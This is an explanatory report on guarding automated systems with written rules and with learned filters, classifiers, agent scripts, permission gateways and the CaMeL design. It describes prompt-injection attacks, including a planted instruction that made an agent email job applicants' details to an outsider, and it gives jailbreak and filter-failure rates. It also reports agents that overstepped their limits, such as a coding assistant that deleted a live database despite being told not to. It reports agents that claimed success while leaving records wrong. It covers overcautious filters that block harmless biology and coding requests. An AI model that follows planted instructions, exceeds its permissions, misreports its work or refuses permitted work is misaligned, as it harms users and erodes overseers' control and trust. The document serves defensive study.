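**d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B**

Here v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ the speed of the car ahead. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes at its maximum rate, B, while the following car accelerates at rate a for its response time, t, and then brakes at only b. The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the car ahead needs to stop. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

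Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second, or about 45 mph, and the response time is half a second. Suppose also that a is 2 meters per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 meters. If the gap falls below that distance, the following car must respond within half a second by braking at 4 meters per second squared or more.

If the engineers instead assume that the following car will also brake at 8, the distance falls to about 13 meters. A low value of b leaves large gaps that other drivers will cut into, while a high one leaves too little room to stop on a wet road where the tires can't grip well enough. Still, b is a single number that engineers and regulators can debate before the car drives anywhere.

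The guarantee holds only if the car measures speeds and distances correctly, responds in time and can brake as hard as assumed. It doesn't hold if the car ahead stops faster than B allows, as it might if it hit a truck. RSS has further rules for side-by-side driving, right of way and limited visibility. The rules are meant only to keep a car from causing a crash, so another driver can still hit a car that follows them all. The safe-distance rule also doesn't determine whether an empty lane is open to traffic.

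Le Large and colleagues tested a simpler check in Mosaic, which takes one trajectory from PDM-Closed and one from a version of FlowDrive with added rules. Mosaic rejects either trajectory if it predicts that the car would cause a collision within two seconds, assuming that other road users keep their speed and direction. If both pass, a hand-written formula picks the better one. If neither does, the car brakes at 8 meters per second squared. Each planner alone caused 25 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios, and with the shared check and stronger emergency braking the number fell to 16. Engineers can trace every rejection to a planner and a reason, but the remaining collisions show that safety still depends heavily on the accuracy of the check's predictions.

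### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

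The human figure comes from police reports, corrected for unreported injury crashes and for where Waymo's cars drive. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, by 68% over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own analysis of injury crashes found its largest reduction, 90%. The size of the benefit evidently depends on which crashes researchers count and what they compare them with.

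Even 271 million miles of driving is too little to establish how often the rarest crashes happen. With no deaths over that distance, the 3/n rule would show only that the death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average.

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept operating on city streets.

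Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, it recalled about 4,000 cars earlier in 2026 after 13 incidents involving closed freeway work zones. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the DMV said its cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes.

The good average and the ban are compatible. A car that enters a closure without hitting anyone doesn't add to the count of injury crashes, however dangerous the entry was, and Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways. Averages over hundreds of millions of miles are good evidence about ordinary city driving but poor evidence about rare situations. They also combine many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about the current version.

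The DMV described what the cars did but not why, so the incidents are evidence about the whole system rather than about learned planning in particular. Its ban is a written limit on where the software may drive, so it keeps driverless Waymos out of freeway work zones whichever component was at fault. Until Waymo shows that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, the ban also prevents all the freeway trips that would have gone well.

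## Filters on what language models read and write

California could limit Waymo's cars with a written ban because anyone can tell whether a car is on a freeway. Limits on text are harder to write. A bank may not want its chatbot to give medical advice, and an AI company may not want its model to help someone build a weapon, but people can ask for either in countless ways. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, and many also add filters. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Hand-written filters work well when the unwanted text has a recognizable form. When the problem is the text's meaning, companies usually need a second learned model, although people still write the policy it is supposed to follow.

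### Word lists and patterns

The simplest filter searches a text for listed words or for a pattern that describes a sequence of characters. It returns a match or no match. It is deterministic and takes almost no compute.

Suppose a bank wants to stop its chatbot from repeating card numbers. Most cards have 16 digits, so the filter can match any 16 digits with an optional space after every fourth. The last digit of a card number is a check on the others, so the filter can then test whether the number is valid. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that developers use for testing, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8. The total is 30, so the filter blocks the message. If the last digit were 2, the total would be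 31 and the message would pass.

A tester can check this filter with a few dozen cases and list its mistakes in advance. It will block about one in ten 16-digit order numbers, because that many pass the second test by chance. It will miss American Express cards, which have 15 digits, and any number spelled out in words. The bank can catch American Express cards by adding one more pattern.

The bank might try to block medical questions in the same way, with a rule that stops any message containing "dose", "symptom" or "diagnosis".

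| Message | Asks for medical advice? | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| What dose of ibuprofen is safe with my blood pressure pills? | Yes | Yes |
| How many of these tablets can I take before bed? | Yes | No |
| My chest feels tight. Can it wait until Monday? | Yes | No |
| Does my travel insurance cover a diagnosis made abroad? | No | Yes |
| What are the symptoms of a card-skimming scam? | No | Yes |

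Adding "tablets" to the list would catch the second message, but it would also stop a customer who wants to buy two tablets on credit. A longer list catches more medical questions but also blocks more harmless ones. No list separates the two groups, because requests for medical advice have no sequence of letters in common. Rules suit properties that a programmer can define by form, such as a number of digits, a maximum length or a list of approved web addresses.

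### Scripted dialogue limits

The chipmaker NVIDIA tried to combine written rules with a language model's ability to interpret meaning. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit that sits between the user and the model. Developers write short scripts, called flows, in a language named Colang. For example, a flow might specify that the chatbot declines to answer questions about politics.

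The toolkit handles each message in three steps:

1. A language model summarizes the message in a standard phrase, such as "ask about politics", using the developer's sample messages as a guide.
2. If the phrase matches a flow, ordinary code takes the next step from that flow. If it doesn't, the language model chooses the next step.
3. The language model words the reply.

A flow can therefore catch a question about politics that contains none of the expected words. But the developer's guarantee covers only the second step, and it holds only if a learned model has first classified the message correctly. In a test on 231 banking questions of 77 kinds, the toolkit needed at least three sample messages for each kind to perform well.

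Developers can also set the toolkit to use a language model to check whether a message or a reply is harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked 93% of harmful requests without these checks and close to 99% with both, though with both it also blocked 2% of harmless requests. Checking the message, generating the reply and checking the reply took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as generating an ordinary reply. Rebedea and colleagues advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

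### Forced output formats

Developers can get a much firmer guarantee by restricting what the model can write. They supply a format, and before the decoder picks each token, the software removes every option that would break the format. If a bank uses a model only to sort messages into "card", "loan", "fraud" or "other", the developer can make those four words the only possible outputs, so the model can't give medical advice whatever the customer writes.

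The guarantee covers the form of the answer but not whether it is right. The model can still label a stolen-card report as "loan". The bank also gives up conversation, which may have been its reason for using a language model. If the developer adds a free-text field for comments, the model can put medical advice there.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a learned model that assigns text to a category. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a widely used classifier from Meta. Its developers wrote a list of risk categories, collected examples based on that list and trained a language model on them. The classifier labels a user's message or a model's reply "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories it violates.

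A learned filter can recognize a paraphrase that no word list contains, but its developers can't promise that it will. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Llama Guard "lacks guaranteed reliability" because the result depends on how well the model understands the categories. Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful replies in English and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones in Meta's own tests, which NVIDIA reproduces on its page for the model. In other languages, it caught 43% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones.

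Later developers used far more data. According to *TWGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard learned from more than 1.19 million examples. Qwen3Guard also has a third category, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. A company can write its own rule for these cases, for example blocking them in a children's app and allowing them in a news archive.

### Models that read a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier has no direct access to the policy. It infers the boundary from thousands of examples that people labeled using the policy, so a company that changes its policy has to retrain the classifier. Llama Guard is more flexible because companies can define their own categories for it, according to *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to read any written policy along with each piece of text and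 return a judgment with its reasoning. A gaming forum could change a sentence in its policy on posts about cheating, and the model would apply the new version to the next post.

This restores part of the control that hand-written rules provide, since people can specify the policy in words and revise it at once. They still can't be sure that the model will apply it as they meant. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model received several policies at once and had to judge each text correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time. A company with several policies needs all of these judgments to be right, though accuracy on each policy can be much higher than the combined score. For example, a model that is right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies gets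 all five right only 47% of the time.

The model's reasoning is also less dependable than a lender's list of lost points. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. The format of the answer may not be enforced either. Mozilla.ai's software for running the model, described on the page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, adds an instruction to end with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", which is a weaker constraint than blocking all other tokens.

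OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reads the policy. Reading and reasoning also take a lot of computation, and in some recent launches OpenAI used as much as 16% of all its computing on an internal version of such a model. For subjects such as biology, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant text and sends only that to the slower model.

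### New languages, policies and harmless replies

Outside researchers have tested these guard models on material unlike their training data. Most report a score called F1, which combines recall, the share of harmful items that the guard catches, with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models in English and Chinese on users' requests, models' final answers and the reasoning that models write before they answer. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested whether guards could tell if a conversation followed a particular written policy, first in English and then with both the conversation and the policy in one of ten African languages. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100:

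| Guard model | TRACE, requests | TRACE, answers | TRACE, reasoning | UbuntuGuard, English | UbuntuGuard, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73 | 66 | 63 | 50 | 38 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 67 | 63 | 51 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88 | 84 | 76 | 64 | 42 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87 | 81 | 80 | 97 | 78 |

Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are about equally good at judging requests in TRACE. In UbuntuGuard, where every conversation comes with its own policy, gpt-oss-safeguard scores much higher because it can read the policy. Qwen3Guard scores lower there partly because its makers trained it to detect their own categories of harm, which don't match those policies.

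Almost every guard did worse in the African languages than in English. PolyGuard, which was trained on many languages, was the exception, but it scored only 58 in English and 61 in the African languages. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 81 on conversations in African languages when the policy was in English, but only 52 when the policy was translated too. A company could avoid some of that loss by keeping its policy in English. Several general-purpose models matched or beat the specialized guards.

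Both tests relied heavily on AI. In TRACE, three language models voted on the correct labels, so a guard is marked correct when it makes the same mistakes they did. Abdullahi and colleagues started from questions that experts in six African countries had written, but GPT-5 wrote the policies, other models wrote the conversations, and Google Translate translated them.

Wu and colleagues also prompted the guards to quote the passage that justified each judgment. The best guard's quotations scored only 12 to 15 out of 100 for overlap with the reference passages. An engineer who wants to know why a guard blocked a message will often get little help from the guard, whereas a pattern filter can show exactly which characters matched.

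Guards also flag harmless answers because the question sounded dangerous. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper from the makers of a competing guard, describes retraining an existing model to reduce such errors. Across six benchmarks, false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912, with the largest gains on two benchmarks made up mostly of safe answers to harmful-sounding questions. The remaining errors show how hard the distinction is, even for developers working on it directly.

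### Why a 1% error rate is too high

A filter's false alarms matter more in real use than in most tests, because harmful requests are rare in real use. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and a filter that catches 95% of them stops 95. If it also blocks 1% of harmless requests, it blocks 9,999 of those, or about 100 for every harmful request.

| Share of harmless requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped per million | Harmless requests stopped for each harmful one stopped | Precision |
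|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 1,053 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 105 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 | 49% |

Hospitals have the same problem with sepsis alerts, but harmful requests are much rarer than sepsis. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would stop only five more harmful requests and barely change the ratio.

An F1 score can hide the problem because it depends on the mix of cases in the test. In TRACE, 57% of the requests are harmful. The filter that stops 1% of harmless requests would have a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 97 on that mix, but an F1 score of 2 on the company's real traffic. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a comparison of 19 guard models, reports the rate of false alarms separately because a guard that flags aggressively can have good recall and still turn away many harmless users.

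Companies can reduce false alarms by using a second, more accurate filter to check requests flagged by a first filter that needs little compute. If the first filter flags 5% of harmless requests and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, only 0.05% of harmless requests are stopped. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little compute rejected most of the picture. The 0.05% estimate is optimistic, because the second filter is more likely than average to wrongly flag a harmless request that the first has wrongly flagged. The second check also lets more harmful requests through, because a request is stopped only if both filters flag it. If the first catches 98% of harmful requests and the second catches 97% of those, the pair catches 95%.

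### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses written rules to produce the training data for a learned filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls these rules a constitution. For chemical weapons, the constitution lists forbidden subjects, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. Without the permitted list, the classifier would refuse too much.

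A language model then writes many requests and answers on each subject, and software translates and rewords them for variety. The researchers train two classifiers on the results and on harmless text from contractors. One classifies the user's request, and the other scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

In automated tests on jailbreak attempts held out of training, the protected model refused more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computation. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, that is 38 additional refusals for each harmful request.

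In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computation the system needs. They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that judges the answer together with the request. They then added a first stage that takes little computation. In the final version, this stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed. For one openly available model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

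If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange and the system combines the two:

**final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier**

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The next table compares the versions. A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the test's eight dangerous questions.

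| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious failures per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, two separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Two stages | 28 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

The new design clearly saves a lot of computation, but it accounts for little of the drop in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, down from 0.38% in 2025, though their own version of the earlier design already refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two-stage version without a probe. Even so, if one request in 10,000 is harmful, a refusal rate of 0.05% means about four harmless requests refused for each harmful one, far fewer than with a typical guard model.

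There is less evidence on serious failures. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They would have expected about four at the earlier design's rate, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Determined adversaries have defeated learned filters, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

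People write the constitution, set the thresholds and choose the values 0.55 and 0.45, so they can specify what they want and adjust how cautious the system is. But the filter is itself a learned model, unlike the monitor in a Simplex design, so they can't tell from the constitution how it will judge a particular message.

### Changing the rules for Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A slightly weaker answer is better for the user than a refusal, so Anthropic could accept more false alarms.

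Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It set the classifiers to catch requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and at first blocked almost all biology questions.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff narrowed the biology filter. They rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The work took several weeks and cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Most questions about lab results and symptoms now get through, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their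 work.

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these mistaken interventions. By September, Anthropic expected some users to see about 60% fewer interventions related to cybersecurity as well.

Retraining can also change behavior unintentionally. In June, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier to block one additional kind of request. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked more than 99% of these requests but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

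A filter also has to be switched on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A hand-written check could have helped where a better classifier would not, because a few lines of code can count the exchanges that have no filter result attached without interpreting their content.

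## Scripts and permission rules for language-model agents

Companies also use language models to issue refunds, change bookings and run commands. An agent that refunds the wrong order does harm even if everything it writes would pass a filter. Developers can limit what agents do by writing scripts, which set the sequence of some steps, and permission rules, which determine whether an action may run. Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, first sold agents that left nearly every decision to a language model, then added a scripting language.

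### The faults Salesforce reported

In the earlier version of Salesforce's Agentforce, the model chose the subject, the action and the reply as the conversation went along. Salesforce's guide for software architects lists the problems this caused. The same request could lead to different actions on different runs, so an agent that passed its tests could behave differently with customers. If a conversation went off topic, the agent could lose details it had already collected and make the customer start again. The agent kept no record of completed steps, so it sometimes went back to them. Even a simple exchange took at least three calls to the model.

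Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that models also drifted from processes or dropped instructions as the processes became more complex. He said that in finance or health care, "90% consistency is not okay". Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, had put the accuracy of its agents at about 93%, but the article doesn't explain how the company measured it.

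Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes drift in an agent used inside the company. The agent quizzed sales staff about new products and started well, but later focused too heavily on minor technical details from a 50-page document.

### A refund in Agent Script

*Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) announced Salesforce's Agent Script language on October 13, 2025, and named order refunds among the tasks that must follow strict steps. The version of Agentforce built around the language became generally available in February 2026. Developers write logic instructions, which run as ordinary code, and prompt instructions, which guide the model in plain language. A state machine works through the script and calls the model only to interpret or write language. Salesforce advises developers to put into code every decision that code can express.

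Salesforce's worked example is a bank transfer, but the same parts can handle a refund. Suppose the online shop with the $200 and 30-day refund limits uses them, and a customer writes, "I sent back the kettle because it leaks. Where's my money?"

1. The model recognizes a refund request and asks for the order number.
2. Code looks up the order, confirms that it belongs to the customer who is logged in, and checks the price and the date. The kettle cost $45 and came back on day 12, so the code sets a variable called "eligible" to true.
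3. The refund action is available only when "eligible" is true. Until then, the software leaves it off the list of tools the model can use.
4. The model calls the refund action. Code takes the amount from the order record, pays it and sets "eligible" back to false.
5. The model tells the customer that the money is on its way.

If the item had cost $260, the script would have withheld the refund action from the model and passed the customer to staff. Even if she had persuaded the model that a manager had promised her an exception, it couldn't have paid her. In the earlier version, the limit could have been only a sentence in the prompt, which the model might not follow. But the script doesn't control everything the model says, so the model could still promise her a refund the shop doesn't owe.

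Scripts can also have bugs. The code that runs before the model's turn runs again after each action, so a developer who puts the payment there could refund the customer twice. If the script doesn't reset "eligible" after a refund, the model may keep issuing refunds. And if the developer lets the model set "eligible", the check no longer guarantees eligibility. Testers can check for all three mistakes with a short list of cases.

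A rule can also cause problems when an agent follows it as written. According to Salesforce, its support agent began recommending competitors' software, so staff told it never to mention another company's product. The agent then couldn't help customers connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. Staff replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee, which leaves the decision to the model.

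Salesforce compares today's agents to interns, who follow a script until they have proved reliable, and expects to loosen the scripts over time. It also says adjusting agents while they are in use is 6 to 10 times faster than traditional coding, but offers no data.

### Why long tasks favor scripts

A task with many steps gives an agent many chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and the agent never corrects one, then:

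**chance of completing n steps = pⁿ**

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A script makes an agent more reliable by reducing the number of steps the model handles. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 67% chance of completing a 20-step task. If code handles 15 of those steps without error, the chance rises to 90%.

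The same formula shows how quickly better models weaken the case for scripts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges it to find the longest task a model can complete with a given chance of success. For a 50% chance, the limit is about 34 steps at 98% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point in reliability per step can therefore make the longest feasible task ten times longer.

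Real agents don't meet the formula's assumptions. An agent that gets an error message can try again, which improves its chances, but one that misreads an order number may get every later step wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes assuming independent errors as a useful starting point but not an established law, and finds that runs tend to go either well or badly off course. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one.

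*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the formula with results from 19 models. The researchers, who work at Postman, a maker of tools for connecting software, built chains of 20 related jobs, such as renewing an expired password and then fetching a record. Multiplying the success rates for the separate jobs predicted that agents would complete 41% of the chains. They completed 74%, or 61% when chains that no model passed are included.

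Part of the difference comes from the grading. An agent had to get the last job right, but an earlier job counted only if later ones depended on it. In successful runs, agents typically made only 14 calls for 20 jobs, so they evidently found shortcuts. In 77% of the failed runs, the agent made all the right changes and got only the final report wrong.

Developers can also correct errors along the way, as *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did after dividing a task into the smallest possible steps. For example, a program can have the model attempt each step three times and take the majority answer. If each attempt has an independent 98% chance of being right, at least two of the three will be right 99.88% of the time, and twenty steps will all succeed about 98% of the time instead of 67%. But people first have to divide the task into steps whose results a program can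 compare, which is already much of the work of writing a script.

### Whether agents are becoming consistent

A refund agent has to succeed every time, so its average success rate can be misleading. τ-bench, a widely used test from the agent company Sierra, therefore also measures how many tasks an agent completes on every one of several attempts. A language model plays the customer, and the test checks whether the agent left the simulated company's database in the right state.

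According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, leading models routinely pass 80% of τ-bench's older airline, retail and telecom tasks on a single attempt. In March 2026 Sierra added a harder test, set in a bank, in which agents must find the right procedures among 698 documents. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, in areas such as retail, hotel bookings and insurance.

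| Test and model | Average success | Tasks completed in every attempt | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra's bank, GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 4 |
| Sierra's bank, GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 4 |
| Business tasks, GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% | 20 |
| Business tasks, Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 20 |
| Business tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 20 |
| Business tasks, Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20 |

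For the best models, the gap between the average success rate and the share of tasks completed in every attempt is narrowing. On the business tasks, it was about 35 percentage points for GPT-5.2 but only 11 for GPT-6 Astra. On Sierra's bank test, it stayed at 16 to 17 points, although the share of tasks completed in all four attempts more than doubled. Kimi-K3's average is close to GPT-6 Astra's, but the share of tasks it completes in every attempt is much lower, so a company can't infer consistency from an average score.

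The newest models' failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed all 20 attempts on 47.5% of tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, that figure would be about 0.03%. A company could therefore run its agent repeatedly on each kind of request, let it handle those it always gets right, and script the others or send them to staff. Requiring 20 successes out of 20 is demanding, since an agent with a 99% success rate on a task would still fall short 18% of the time. But 20 successes are too few to show that an agent is safe with thousands of customers.

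In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), where the simulated customers express emotions, even the strongest agents solved only about a third of the tasks in every one of three attempts. Rabanser and colleagues found that over two years of model releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, a test of open-ended research tasks. They suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behavior easier, which would be a reason to add structure with a script.

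The average on the bank test is still rising. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* lists a top score of 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max but gives no figure for repeated success. All these scores are rough because the customers are simulated and the answer keys can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

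*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Salesforce study published in May 2025, found that leading agents completed about 58% of business tasks when the request came in one message, but only 35% when they had to draw out the details over several. They did best at following a defined workflow, where the top agents passed 83% of tasks. Such workflows are also the easiest work for developers to put into code. The agents almost never recognized requests for confidential information unless prompted to, and the extra prompting often lowered their success on other tasks. The models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well out of date, so the scores are a poor measure of current agents.

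### Permission rules outside the model

Developers can't script a task when they don't know the steps in advance, but they can still prohibit some actions. Putting the prohibition in the prompt is unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite being told not to. On long tasks, agents also shorten their record of earlier events, and *The Horizon Gap* notes that this can remove a safety limit that hasn't yet been relevant.

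Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a system that keeps such rules outside the agent. It became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The agent sends each request for a tool to a gateway, which checks it against the company's rules and passes it on or refuses it. AWS says the gateway blocks everything by default. Developers write the exceptions in Cedar, a language for permission rules, or describe them in plain English for software to translate. Someone should check the translation, because the gateway would enforce any mistake in it.

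The shop could permit refunds only when the amount is below $200 and the order belongs to the logged-in customer. The gateway would then block a request for $250 whatever reason the agent gave. Like the runtime monitors in aircraft, the gateway can restrict a component that nobody has verified. AWS describes the enforcement as deterministic for every action that goes through the gateway, but it doesn't cover tools the agent can reach some other way.

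A limit on single actions can also miss a harmful series of them. Ten refunds of $190 would each pass the shop's rule. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, describes rules AWS has since added that depend on what an agent has already done. These rules can also reduce an agent's permissions once nobody is supervising it.

Since June 2026, AgentCore rules have been able to use the results of content filters, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). For instance, a company could block an outgoing message if a filter finds sensitive information in it. The gateway always applies that rule, but whether it blocks the right messages depends on whether the filter classifies the text correctly.

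### Separating instructions from data in CaMeL

Agents also read emails, web pages and documents that strangers may have written. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in one of these texts, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A list of permitted tools offers little protection if the attack uses tools the agent needs for its job. For example, an assistant allowed to send email can also send it to the wrong person.

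CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers and others introduced in 2025, guards against instructions hidden in the data an agent reads by dividing the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of some meeting notes. The first model receives only this request, not the notes, and writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarized and sends Julie the result. The second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no access to tools. Ordinary code runs the program. An instruction hidden in the notes may spoil the summary, but it can't add a second recipient, because the program is already written.

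The code also tags each piece of data with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. A security policy can then stop the agent from sending Julie anything based on a document she isn't allowed to see.

The separation itself can have little effect on how useful agents are. In a small test with GPT-5.2, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents answered every harmless query with or without CaMeL, and that an attack failed in all five trials with CaMeL. They then tested a version for teams of agents on a larger set of tasks. It completed fewer tasks than agents without CaMeL, but the difference tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest for the strongest ones.

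These tests used no security policies, which seem to account for much of the drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL with and without the policies. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With them, every attack failed, but the share of tasks completed fell sharply. A company that wants the stronger protection therefore has to write policies narrow enough to allow ordinary work.

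The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, an agent retrieved job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent put the details into a message to a third agent, which was supposed to send them to the intended recipient. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it followed the planted instruction and also emailed the details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL without the fix, and 0.0% with the fix.

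### What a permitted action can still get wrong

Neither a gateway nor CaMeL can ensure that an action is correct. If a customer who bought a kettle and a toaster returns only the kettle, the agent may refund the toaster instead. The gateway would allow this because its rule covers only the amount and the customer.

In Li and colleagues' business tasks, an average of 10.3% of failures involved a change that went through but left the records wrong, sometimes while the agent reported success. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share was about 2%. Most failures came from agents that didn't recover when a tool returned an error or a search found nothing. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for every model they tested.

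In some cases, no rule about the source of data can settle what an agent should do. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a bill by following the instructions on it. The account number comes from a document that a stranger may have altered, but the user asked the agent to follow that document. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently built defenses met the same kind of case, which suggests a limit of the approach rather than a flaw in one design. The shop or its customer could require a person to confirm each payment, but that works only if the person actually checks.

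### Auto mode in Claude Code

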